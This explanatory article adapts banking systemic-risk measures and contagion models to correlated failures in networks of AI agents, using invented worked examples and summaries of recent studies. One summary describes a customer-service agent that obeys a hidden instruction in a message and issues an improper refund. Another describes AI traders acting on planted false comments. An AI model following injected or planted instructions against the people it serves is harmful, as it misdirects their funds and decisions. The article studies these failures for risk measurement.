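Suppose an operator has logged 1,000 episodes, each a single task that a network of agents worked on together. The figures are invented.

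| | Network fails | Network succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A fails | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Agent A succeeds | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The network fails in 30% of the episodes in which A fails and in about 0.5% of the others. The difference, 29.5 percentage points, is the counterpart of ΔCoVaR. It compares probabilities because value-at-risk is too crude for outcomes that are only success or failure. If a network failure counts as a loss of 1, the network's 1% value-at-risk is 1 when A fails and 0 when A succeeds. These values would be the same if the network failed in all of A's failures or in only one of them. An operator that logs the loss from each episode could calculate ΔCoVaR directly.

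A counterpart of marginal expected shortfall (MES) is an agent's failure rate in episodes where the network fails. Agent A failed in 15 of the 20 episodes where the network failed, or 75%, compared with 5% of all episodes.

If the episodes are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44% for the 30% estimate and from about 0.2% to 1.2% for the 0.5% estimate. The two rates clearly differ, but a ranking of several agents with conditional rates between 25% and 35% would be unreliable.

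*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measures correlated failure among three AI agents that decide whether the events people bet on have happened. It reports the probability that one agent is wrong when another is wrong, and finds correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the agents' errors. The agents often failed on the same questions, typically because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

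### The same log without any causation

That explanation could apply to the invented log too. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 inputs are hard, perhaps because they are badly scanned documents.

| Input | Agent A | Episodes | Network failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Fails | 30 | 15 |
| Hard | Succeeds | 10 | 5 |
| Ordinary | Fails | 20 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Succeeds | 940 | 0 |

The totals are the same as before, but the network now fails on half of the hard inputs, whether or not A fails, and on none of the ordinary inputs. An operator who replaced A with a perfect agent would still see about 20 network failures.

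Sorting the episodes by difficulty would reveal this only if the log records what made the inputs hard. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example of how records can mislead. In a large collection of attacks on AI agents, responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. That figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design rather than a special vulnerability to such responses, because the designers had placed the attack in a service response in 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified.

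### Re-running episodes

With AI agents, an operator can often settle the question by experiment, whereas nobody can re-run September 2008 with a solvent Lehman Brothers. The operator returns each of the 50 episodes in which A failed to the moment before A's output reached the other agents, then continues it twice, once with A's recorded output and once with a correct one. If A's errors cause the network to fail, the network should fail in about 15 of the 50 episodes with the recorded output and in almost none with the correct output. If hard inputs are responsible, the network should fail in about 15 either way.

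The runs with the recorded output are essential because agents do not behave identically every time. Suppose hard inputs caused the 15 joint failures, and the operator re-runs them only with A's output corrected. If each run has an even chance of failing again, about seven or eight will succeed by chance, and A will seem to have caused the failures. The test can also miss a failure that A did cause. If the operator replaces A with another agent that has the same weakness, the network will fail again, and A will seem not to have been the cause.

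*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software for experiments of this kind on single agents. The software changes one step of a recorded run, lets the agent continue from there many times, and compares the share of bad outcomes. The user can redraw the agent's decision, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. In one example, a customer service agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction and issues an improper refund. The step that issues the refund just carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier. AI models that only read transcripts are bad at finding the step where the decision was made, and the best of them identified the right step about 14% of the time on a standard test.

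The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method for groups of agents. It keeps the conversation fixed up to a certain point, samples alternative messages from one agent, and compares what happens afterwards. This is close to replacing A in the invented log. For real tasks, Pakhomov and Nijkamp report results from the ChainSWE benchmark, where coding agents that started from a correct code base had a success rate of 58.9% per bug, compared with 36.5% for agents that inherited the results of earlier repairs.

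Restoring an episode exactly can be difficult, and checking the restored copies only against one another may not reveal errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. It is unclear how much such errors matter for real agents, because a fixed script chose the actions in this test and the final results were the same in all cases.

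Other limits are more serious. Models that run on a provider's servers can answer identical requests differently, so the operator has to repeat each run and compare failure rates. Shah has validated the software only on artificial cases with known causes, and excludes real tools with side effects. An operator can re-run a payment in a simulation, but the simulated recipient may not behave like the real one.

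### Why adding agents stops helping

Operators often give the same task to several agents and average their answers, hoping that individual errors will cancel out. Correlation limits how far this works. Let each agent's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents. The variance of the average of N errors is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

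variance of pooled error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the part divided by N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays. If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.3, the pooled variance is 0.37 with ten agents and 0.307 with a hundred, and it never falls below 0.3 however many are added. Pooling an unlimited number of these agents therefore reduces variance about as much as pooling 3.3 independent ones.

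This floor applies to averages. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves that when agents vote, the correlation between pairs does not determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose there are two large groups of agents. In the first, each agent fails 40% of the time on the hardest fifth of tasks and never on the rest. In the second, each agent fails 56% of the time on the hardest tenth of tasks and about 2.7% of the time on the rest. Both groups have an average failure rate of 8% and a correlation of about 0.35, but the majority in the first group is almost never wrong, while the majority in the second is wrong on nearly all of the hardest tenth.

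Voting works well when agents fail on different inputs. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a vote among replicated agents that listed hazard codes for chemicals corrected 36 of 37 individual failures. The two models that made the errors failed on different substances, one model on one substance and the other on three. But the test included only seven substances, so there was a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap even if the failures were unrelated.

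### How often language models err together

Different language models make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more answer options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

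More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because two good models that both give the right answer would both be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. Some wrong answers are also tempting to almost anyone, so models would agree on them more often than if they chose wrong answers at random.

Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on a whole job market, in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%. Applying to many firms therefore helps an applicant less if the firms' models judge alike. These rejections were not necessarily mistakes, since firms that all judged well would also reject the same weak applicants.

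*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while earlier research usually found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 would reduce the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% for three independent models.

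However, the measure produces some of this correlation. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who know nothing and always answer 50% would have errors of +0.5 whenever an event did not happen and −0.5 whenever it did, so their errors would be perfectly correlated. The comparison with humans is also inexact because the human figure comes from other studies.

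Models can also share weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, estimate how many different attacks it would take to compromise a given share of a group of models. They trained ten small models on the output of one stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5.3%, so testing each model separately would have understated the change.

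An operator would like to predict which models will fail together before relying on them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) propose doing this with file compression. They compress two models' responses to the same open-ended prompts, first separately and then together. The more space is saved by compressing them together, the more structure the responses share. The method also adjusts for how often each character appears. Among 38 models, pairs with less shared structure were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, after a correction for how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer.

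The association was negative on all ten benchmarks but modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Differences in the meaning of the responses had almost no predictive value on their own. The method uses few enough resources to be practical for screening candidate models, but Tieman and Markou tested models answering questions, without the tools and memory that agents have.

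### Traders in a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, test correlation between models and its effects in a financial setting. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five responses per scenario and estimated how much of its trading responded to the price gap. They call this part corrective because it pushes the price towards the true value. They measured how strongly the remaining, non-corrective trading was correlated between models.

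The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. A regression on the pair's average capability and whether the two models shared a provider explained 47.5% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by a chatbot leaderboard score, and 58% when it was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning. Capability was a significant predictor in both cases (p = 0.001 or less), but sharing a provider was not (p = 0.39 and 0.28). Pooling more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model, so an unlimited number of these models would reduce variance about as much as two independent ones.

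The evidence on providers is weaker than it appears from the p-values. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and the paper lists at most two models from any company, so no more than three pairs could have shared a provider. With so few, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the result on capability is less certain than it looks. Non-corrective trading is not necessarily a mistake either, and two models that both react sensibly to volatility will also have correlated behaviour.

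Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The researchers ran each set-up five times and measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

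More AI traders meant a smaller tracking error for all three models tested. The models differed mainly in how strongly they traded on a price gap. With only AI traders, the error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the most aggressive; 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5; and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general benchmarks but had the largest error here, because of its caution rather than correlation.

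In another experiment, every AI trader received eight comments each round with the false claim that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to use a lower estimate. In markets with only AI traders, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Adding AI traders now made the market worse because they all acted on the same false information.

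This shows that a shared source of information can turn a stabilising group of agents into a destabilising one. Despite what the title suggests, it does not show that more capable models make markets riskier, because the false comments would have created a common error at any level of capability. Each simulation also used copies of a single model, so none could test whether a mixture of models would have done better. The misinformation results come from only three runs per set-up, and Ross and colleagues did not test how the effects change with the number of traders.

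### A rare shock to every agent

The average correlation between agents can be low even in the most dangerous case, in which agents are nearly independent until a rare event hits all of them. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, analyse this case in an August 2026 monograph. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimated from real agents.

In their model, each agent has an ordinary loss that is independent of the others. In addition, with probability p, a fault in the shared foundation model costs every agent M. In a very large group, the ordinary losses average out to their mean, μ, but the common loss does not. If p is no greater than q, the share of worst cases under consideration, the expected shortfall of the average loss is

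expected shortfall = μ + pM/q

If a shock with a probability of 0.5% adds a loss of 100 to an ordinary loss of 1, half of the worst 1% of cases are shocks, with an average loss of 101, and half are ordinary, with a loss of 1. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss across that worst 1%, is therefore 51, compared with a mean loss of 1.5 across all cases. Adding more agents cannot reduce this shortfall. In a simulation with other numbers, Nagaraj and Lee found an expected shortfall of 0.752 for 2,048 agents, where the formula gives 0.750. This result confirms the algebra but does not show that real agents face shocks of this kind.

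The measures discussed so far could easily miss such a shock. The 1% value-at-risk is only 1, since the loss exceeds that in 0.5% of cases. If ordinary losses have a standard deviation of 20, the correlation between two agents is about 0.11, which looks harmless. A log of 200 independent episodes has a 37% chance of containing no shock. An operator therefore needs to create the shock in a test, for example by feeding all the agents the same corrupted update.

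### Whether AI harm has a counterpart to capital

SRISK measures how much capital a bank would lack in a crisis, so applying it to AI agents requires an equivalent of capital. Nagaraj and Lee argue that none exists because AI harm has no common unit, the protections against it are not interchangeable, and some of the harm is irreversible.

Bank losses are all measured in money, whereas an AI agent might leak passwords, misdirect funds and break a regulation in one session. These harms have no obvious common unit, but a supervisor could still calculate a single total by giving each a monetary value, as courts and insurers regularly do. The total would be contestable because it depends on value judgements, which the supervisor could state openly.

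A pound of capital covers a pound of loss wherever in the bank it arises. Protection against AI harm comes from containment, meaning controls that limit what an agent can damage, such as restricted permissions, review, roll-back and shutdown. These controls are less interchangeable than capital. Extra reviewers cannot make up for a missing back-up once a database has been deleted, and the amount of harm a control prevents depends on timing and luck. Bank buffers are not fully interchangeable either. Bear Stearns, for example, ran out of cash despite reporting enough capital.

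The argument is strongest for irreversible harm. Capital can replace money that a bank loses, but it cannot make a leaked medical record secret again. A supervisor could calculate whether the company running the agent has enough capital to compensate the victims, but that would not measure how much harm the company could prevent. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that review cannot stop the irreversible action, which is false where, for example, a person has to approve every large payment before it is sent.

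For reversible harm, the monograph contains a measure close to SRISK. Both compare a need with a buffer under stress. The monograph's measure takes the harm an agent could do in a given situation and subtracts the containment that still works in that situation. Both quantities refer to a single type of harm, so they have the same unit. In one example, an agent has a normal reach of 1 and containment worth 1.5. In calm conditions, only 30% of the reach is active and all the containment works, so the result is 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2, a surplus. Under stress, unused permissions become active and raise the possible harm to 2.2, while only 40% of the containment works, so the result is 2.2 − 0.6 = 1.6, a shortfall.

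Nagaraj and Lee add these results across agents, so one agent's surplus can cancel another's shortfall. For example, an agent with a surplus of 1.2 and another with a shortfall of 1.6 would have a combined shortfall of only 0.4. Unless the two can share their controls, it is safer to count only the shortfall of 1.6, as SRISK does. An operator would have a separate figure for each type of reversible harm, and would need a limit on the probability of each irreversible one. Nobody has yet estimated such figures for a real network.

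### Whether using several models helps

Nagaraj and Lee advise limiting dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. Ross and colleagues argue that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. The two positions partly concern different faults. An outage or a bad update at one provider affects only the agents that use its models, even if other models reason similarly. A misleading document or a false news story can affect all agents, whichever provider they use.

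Ross and colleagues mathematically divide an agent's non-corrective behaviour into a part shared with its model family, a part shared with every agent in the same environment, and a part unique to the agent. Mixing model families reduces only the first part. In their simulated market, the main common influence was that all traders started with the same portfolio and therefore ran out of cash or shares at similar times. Giving the traders different starting portfolios would help with that, but changing their models would not.

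Much larger samples also suggest that models from the same provider tend to make the same errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after controlling for accuracy and other features. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, less than the 5.5 points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy. Using different providers therefore seems to reduce agreement on wrong answers somewhat, but most of it remains.

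Splitting agents between independent models can make total failure much rarer without reducing expected shortfall. Suppose an operator splits the agents in the earlier example equally between two models, each with its own independent 0.5% chance of a shock. The chance that every agent fails at once falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40,000. But a shock to half the agents is about twice as likely as the original shock, so the expected shortfall in the worst 1% of cases is still 51. With four models it falls to about 26. If the same event triggers the shock in every model, adding models changes neither figure.

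Agents that use different models can also fail together because of how they interact. In a theorem separate from their work on contagion, Nagaraj and Lee assume that agents copy one another more under stress. In their example, each agent passes on 10% of its peers' average harm in normal conditions and 60% under stress, which happens 3% of the time. The group's expected shortfall in the worst 5% of cases is then about 0.29, compared with a mean of 0.17, although the agents share no model and face no common shock to their losses. Nagaraj and Lee describe the increase in copying under stress as a conjecture that experiments could test.

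Some evidence suggests that communication between agents increases correlation. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compared agents that worked separately with agents that debated or passed answers along a chain. Both kinds of communication often made agents more likely to succeed or fail together. The correlations were also much stronger on some question sets than on others, so a correlation measured on a public benchmark may be a poor guide to a network doing different work.

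Joint failures are better measured on the operator's own tasks, with the agents communicating as they would in use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among six ways such systems can fail, and recommends starting with simulations and increasing the agents' exposure to real consequences in stages. An operator choosing a second model could give both models the same difficult or misleading inputs and count how often they fail together. A cheaper model with different weaknesses may be a better addition than a stronger one that repeats the first model's mistakes.

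## Models of contagion between banks

Contagion models trace how losses pass from one bank to another, which share prices alone cannot show. A modeller maps who owes money to whom, imposes a loss on one bank and calculates which others fail. The result depends on how accurate the map is and which mechanisms the modeller includes.

### The clearing model

When banks owe one another money, what bank A can pay may depend on what bank B pays, which may in turn depend on what A pays. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solve for all the payments at once. In their model, no bank pays out more than it has (limited liability), and shareholders keep nothing until creditors are paid in full. A bank that cannot pay in full divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to their claims.

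Let L_i be the total that bank i owes, e_i the cash it receives from outside the network, and s_ji the share of bank j's debts that it owes to i. Bank i then pays

p_i = min(L_i, e_i + Σ_j s_ji × p_j)

A clearing vector is a set of payments that satisfies this equation for every bank at once. It is a fixed point, meaning that putting the payments into the right-hand side returns the same payments.

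The following three banks are invented.

| Bank | Owes A | Owes B | Owes C | Outside cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| B | 30 | – | 30 | 24 |
| C | 20 | 0 | – | 5 |

All three can pay in full, which leaves A with a net worth of 5, B with 4 and C with 55. Now suppose A's outside cash falls from 35 to 10. If the others pay in full, A has 60 to meet debts of 80, so it defaults. It would pay 30 to each creditor, leaving B with 54 to meet debts of 60, so B defaults too. But B's default reduces what A receives, so the two payments have to satisfy a pair of equations:

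p_A = 10 + 20 + p_B/2

p_B = 24 + p_A/2

The solution is p_A = 56 and p_B = 52. C receives 54 instead of 70 and can still pay its debt of 20, so the process stops.

Eisenberg and Noe call this procedure the fictitious default algorithm. A 1999 draft of their paper, which Bleicher (2010) attached to *Meeting with Bloomberg LP*, a memorandum for the SEC, explains the algorithm's advantages. Each round adds at least one defaulting bank, so a network of n banks needs at most n rounds, whereas checking every possible set of defaulters could take up to 2^n checks. The order of default also distinguishes A, which fails even if everyone else pays, from B, which fails only because A does. According to the draft, Kuwait's monetary authorities used a different method to solve a problem of the same form when settling debts after the al-Manakh stock market crash.

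Eisenberg and Noe proved that a clearing vector always exists and is unique under mild conditions. A later paper with the same main title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), proves that it is unique if at least one firm in the network has cash. If no firm has cash, there can be more than one. For example, two banks that owe each other 10 and own nothing else could both pay the same amount, anywhere from 0 to 10.

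The model is still in use. *Can Nash inform capital requirements?* (Ararat and Feinstein, 2025), for example, uses it to test a way of dividing capital requirements among banks. But the model only redistributes losses, because it assumes that bankruptcy costs nothing and that nobody sells assets at a loss or refuses to renew a loan. When A's cash fell by 25, the three banks' net worth fell by 5, 4 and 16, a total of 25.

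### Why dense networks have rarer but larger outbreaks

Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, study large networks of banks in which links form at random. They assume that a lender recovers nothing from a failed borrower, which makes default harsher than in Eisenberg and Noe's model. Each bank divides a fixed total of loans evenly among its borrowers, so a bank with more borrowers lends less to each.

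The main simulation in Gai and Kapadia's 2008 draft has 1,000 identical banks. Each bank's capital equals 4% of its assets, and loans to other banks make up 20% of its assets, spread evenly among its borrowers. A bank with five borrowers or fewer is vulnerable to a single failure, because it would lose at least 4% of its assets, enough to wipe out its capital. A bank with ten borrowers would lose only 2% and survive.

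Whether failures can spread widely depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further banks that one failing bank brings down. If banks have z lenders and z borrowers on average, a failing bank has about z lenders. Each of them already has one borrower, the failed bank, and is vulnerable if it has no more than four others. With random links,

branching ratio = z × probability that a lender has at most four other borrowers

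This ratio is about 0.5 when z is 0.5, 2.4 when z is 3, and 0.8 when z is 8. When it is below one, each wave of failures tends to be smaller than the last. When it is above one, a large outbreak is possible, though the first failure may still happen where it can't spread. Contagion is therefore possible only between two levels of connection, because there are too few links to carry it below the lower level and too few vulnerable banks above the upper one. Researchers use the same ratio to study how harmful behaviour spreads between AI agents.

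Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 networks at each level of connection, z. In each network, they wiped out the outside assets of one random bank and counted an outbreak if more than 5% of banks failed. The probability of an outbreak peaked at about 80% when z was between 3 and 4. When z was above 8, there were never more than five outbreaks in 1,000 networks, but every bank failed in each outbreak. A bank with ten borrowers can survive one of them failing but not two, so its many links protect it when failures are rare but expose it to several at once when failures are common.

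Gai and Kapadia call such a system robust yet fragile. It can survive many shocks and then collapse when one of the same size hits a weak point, so past resilience is poor evidence of safety. They suggest that rich countries' financial systems are near or above the upper limit, citing a study that found an average of 15 links. But that study examined payments between banks, which can create very different exposures from loans.

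If a bank's total lending to other banks grows more than proportionately with its number of borrowers, extra links always increase the risk of contagion. Allowing lenders to recover part of their money makes outbreaks less likely but doesn't change the general pattern. Real networks have a few highly connected banks and many with few links. According to *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025), simulated networks with this structure withstand the failure of a random bank better but are more fragile when the most connected banks fail.

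### Small and large shocks

Dense links can also protect banks from small losses and spread large ones, even when the position of the first failure makes no difference. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, prove this with an extended version of the clearing model. Each bank earns a from its investments and owes v to senior creditors, such as depositors, who have to be paid before other banks. In normal times it therefore has a − v to spare. One of the n banks then loses ε. The threshold between a small and a large shock is

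ε* = n × (a − v)

which is all the spare money in the system.

Suppose ten banks each earn 32, owe 30 in senior debt, owe 50 to other banks and are owed 50 by other banks. The threshold is 20. The table gives the number of failures, including the first bank, in three networks. In the ring, each bank owes its full 50 to the next. In the complete network, each bank owes the same amount to every other bank. The divided network is two complete groups of five with no links between them.

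| Network | Shock of 15 | Shock of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Complete | 1 | 10 |
| Divided | 5 | 5 |

A shock of 15 uses up the first bank's spare 2 and leaves it 13 short. In the complete network, nine lenders share this loss and lose about 1.4 each, less than the 2 each has spare, so they all survive. In the ring, the next bank bears the whole 13, absorbs 2 and passes on 11, and banks keep failing until the remaining loss is small enough for one bank to absorb.

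With a shock of 25, the shortfall is 23. The nine lenders in the complete network have only 18 to spare between them, so they all fail. The divided network protects the five banks in the other group, but the first bank's senior creditors lose 15 instead of 5. Acemoglu and colleagues judge networks mainly by the number of failures and treat the depositors' loss as a transfer. A government that has promised to protect deposits might prefer a different network.

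The general results hold for networks in which all banks have the same, sufficiently large, total claims on and debts to other banks. The simplest version also assumes that a bank recovers nothing by ending its investments early. Under these assumptions, the complete network is the most stable and the ring the least stable for shocks below the threshold. For shocks above it, both are the least stable, and a network with sufficiently weak links between two groups is more stable. If several banks suffer the same loss, the threshold is divided by the number of banks hit, so several moderate shocks can have the same effect as one large shock.

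Even for small shocks, spreading loans more evenly does not always help. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which evening out a bank's debts to its two neighbours shifts losses from a neighbour that will fail anyway to one that would otherwise barely survive.

### Why simulations found little contagion

To test whether these mechanisms matter in practice, researchers take actual or estimated loans between a country's banks, simulate one bank's failure and trace the resulting losses. Caccioli reports that such simulations typically produce little contagion. Gai and Kapadia, drawing partly on a survey by Upper, report more mixed results. Studies of the United States and the United Kingdom found limited scope for contagion, while those of Germany and the Netherlands found somewhat more.

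Average losses from contagion between banks can be low even when the worst case is severe. Elsinger, Lehar and Summer combined a map of loans between Austrian banks with models of market and credit losses, which can weaken many banks at once. They found that contagious failures were relatively rare but affected a large part of the banking system when they occurred. Mistrulli found something similar in Italy, where only a small share of banks could start a cascade, but the worst cascades reached large parts of the system.

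Glasserman and Young showed that contagion in a clearing model has limits that don't depend on the pattern of loans. Let w be the net worth of the first bank, W the combined net worth of a group of other banks, and β the share of the first bank's debts that it owes to banks. Its owners absorb the first w of any loss, and at most a share β of the rest reaches other banks. Since these losses have to use up the whole group's net worth to make all of it fail, the first bank has to lose at least

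w + W/β

The first bank is therefore no more likely to bring down the whole group than it is to lose this much. If w is 5, W is 10 and β is 20%, the required loss is 55. In the earlier example, A owes money only to banks, so β is 1, and it would have to lose 5 + 59 = 64 to bring down both B and C. A has only 35 of outside cash to lose, so no rearrangement of the loans could make both fail.

Acemoglu and colleagues object that this model leaves out senior creditors, which implicitly limits how large a shock can be. If a bank must pay its depositors before it pays other banks, more of its losses reach those banks.

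A more basic reply is that the bound applies to a process that does not create new losses. Caccioli asks why regulators worry so much about a failing bank if default contagion is small, and answers that distress can spread before any bank defaults and that loans between banks interact with other channels, particularly sales of assets that many banks hold. Lenders can also withdraw funding, which transmits distress from lender to borrower, the opposite direction from a default. In the runs Bernanke described, lenders withdrew because they feared losses that had not yet happened. A simulation with only loans and defaults omits these effects, so its results are evidence about one channel rather than about the safety of the system.

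### DebtRank

In a model where losses spread only through default, a bank that loses 99% of its capital does no harm to its lenders, because it can still repay them. *DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) instead lets losses spread as soon as a borrower weakens. If a borrower loses a tenth of its capital, its lender writes down the loan by a tenth.

Let h_i(t) be the share of its original capital that bank i has lost by round t. Let W_ij be the amount that i has lent to j, divided by i's capital and capped at 1. The update rule is

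h_i(t) = min{1, h_i(t−1) + Σ_j W_ij × h_j(t−1)}

The sum includes only banks j that first became distressed in the previous round. Each bank passes on losses only once, though it can still suffer further losses. This prevents a loss from going round a loop for ever.

Suppose banks A, B and C have capital of 40, 50 and 30. B has lent 20 to A, so W_BA is 20/50, or 0.4. C has lent 3 to A and 15 to B, so W_CA is 0.1 and W_CB is 0.5. A has lent 8 to C, so W_AC is 0.2. A then loses half its capital.

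| Share of capital lost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| After round 1 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| After round 2 | 51% | 20% | 15% |

In round 1, B loses 0.4 × 50% = 20% and C loses 0.1 × 50% = 5%. In round 2, C loses another 0.5 × 20% = 10% because of B's distress, and A loses another 0.2 × 5% = 1% because of C's. All three banks have now passed on losses once, so the process ends. A model that counts only defaults would find no contagion, since no bank has failed.

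DebtRank is the share of the network's economic value lost in this process, excluding the initial loss. If the three banks have equal value, DebtRank is the average of 1%, 20% and 15%, or 12%. To rank institutions, the modeller makes each one fail completely in turn and compares the results. In this example, A scores about 23%, B 20% and C 9%.

Because each bank transmits losses only once, C passed on its first loss of 5% but not the further 10% it suffered in round 2. Caccioli describes a later version that passes on every new loss, which raises the result for A's initial 50% loss from 12% to about 13.5%. In that version, even a tiny shock grows until a bank defaults if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of W values is greater than one. This eigenvalue is the factor by which losses eventually grow or shrink each round, so its role is similar to that of the branching ratio. Here it is about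 0.36, so losses die out.

Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to 22 large recipients of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, which totalled about $1.2 trillion at their peak. Their average DebtRank rose from 0.08 at the beginning of the crisis to 0.52 at its height. Many firms could then each affect more than 70% of the network's value, although each held less than 10% of its assets. The correlation between DebtRank and asset size was always below 0.4, so a firm's size was a poor guide to its rank.

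These figures are based on the firms' shareholdings in one another at the end of 2007, because data on loans between them were confidential. They therefore do not measure contagion through loans. The study kept this network fixed while the firms' market values changed from period to period, so the sharp rise in DebtRank came from falling share prices rather than new links. Even if DebtRank gave an earlier warning than other network measures, as claimed, it is not independent of the market data behind SRISK.

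The proportional write-down is also a strong assumption. A borrower that loses a tenth of its capital may still be almost certain to repay, and if it does, a lender that holds the loan until it is due loses nothing. Caccioli describes a non-linear version in which small losses have little effect on lenders and larger losses have a greater effect. This seems more realistic, though the modeller then has to decide how quickly lenders lose confidence.

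Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that standard measures of a bank's centrality in a network may not identify the most dangerous bank. These measures suit linear interactions, but debt is non-linear because a lender loses nothing until the borrower's other resources run out. For large shocks in their model, the most dangerous bank is the one closest to all the others by what they call harmonic distance, which takes into account every chain of debts between two banks and the size of each debt.

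### Forced sales

Banks that have never lent to one another can still transmit losses by selling assets that both hold. Gai and Kapadia add this to their model with a simple price rule:

price = e^(−αx)

where x is the fraction of the system's assets that failing banks have sold and the starting price is 1. They set α so that selling a tenth of the assets lowers the price by 10%, which makes α about 1.05.

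In Gai and Kapadia's simulation, outside assets equal 80% of each bank's total assets and capital equals 4%. A 5% fall in the price of outside assets would wipe out every bank's capital. By the rule above, the price falls that far once banks have sold about 4.9% of the system's assets, the holdings of roughly 49 of the 1,000 banks. Adding forced sales made little difference to the main results, partly because outbreaks were already so large. The model assumes that banks sell only after failing, which probably understates the danger.

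Banks often sell assets before they fail, to control their own risk. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 4 has a leverage of 25. If its assets lose 1% of their value, its capital falls to 3 and its leverage rises to 33. To bring leverage back to 25, the bank has to sell 24 of its assets and repay debt. A loss of 1 has then led to sales of 24, before counting any further fall in price. In models that Caccioli reviews, such early sales make the system less stable than if banks did nothing until they failed, and the harder banks try to restore their leverage, the less stable the system becomes. Borio described the same conflict between individual prudence and collective safety.

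The evidence for this channel is stronger than for defaults alone. Caccioli concludes that empirical studies of banking systems, taken together, find larger effects from shared assets than from loans between banks. One model, based on the balance sheets of US commercial banks in 2007, had some success in identifying which banks failed between 2008 and 2011. This test is useful because most contagion simulations are not compared with actual failures. But a bank that held a lot of falling assets might have failed without any forced sales, so the result does not separate contagion from the banks' direct losses.

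The channels can also strengthen each other. Caccioli and colleagues simulated the Austrian banking system with loans alone, shared assets alone, and both. When banks' outside assets were similar enough, the combination could destabilise the system even though neither channel caused large cascades by itself. A study of Mexican banks also found that estimates that ignored the interaction seriously understated losses. Adding separate estimates for each channel can therefore give a total that is much too low.

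### Reconstructing missing exposures

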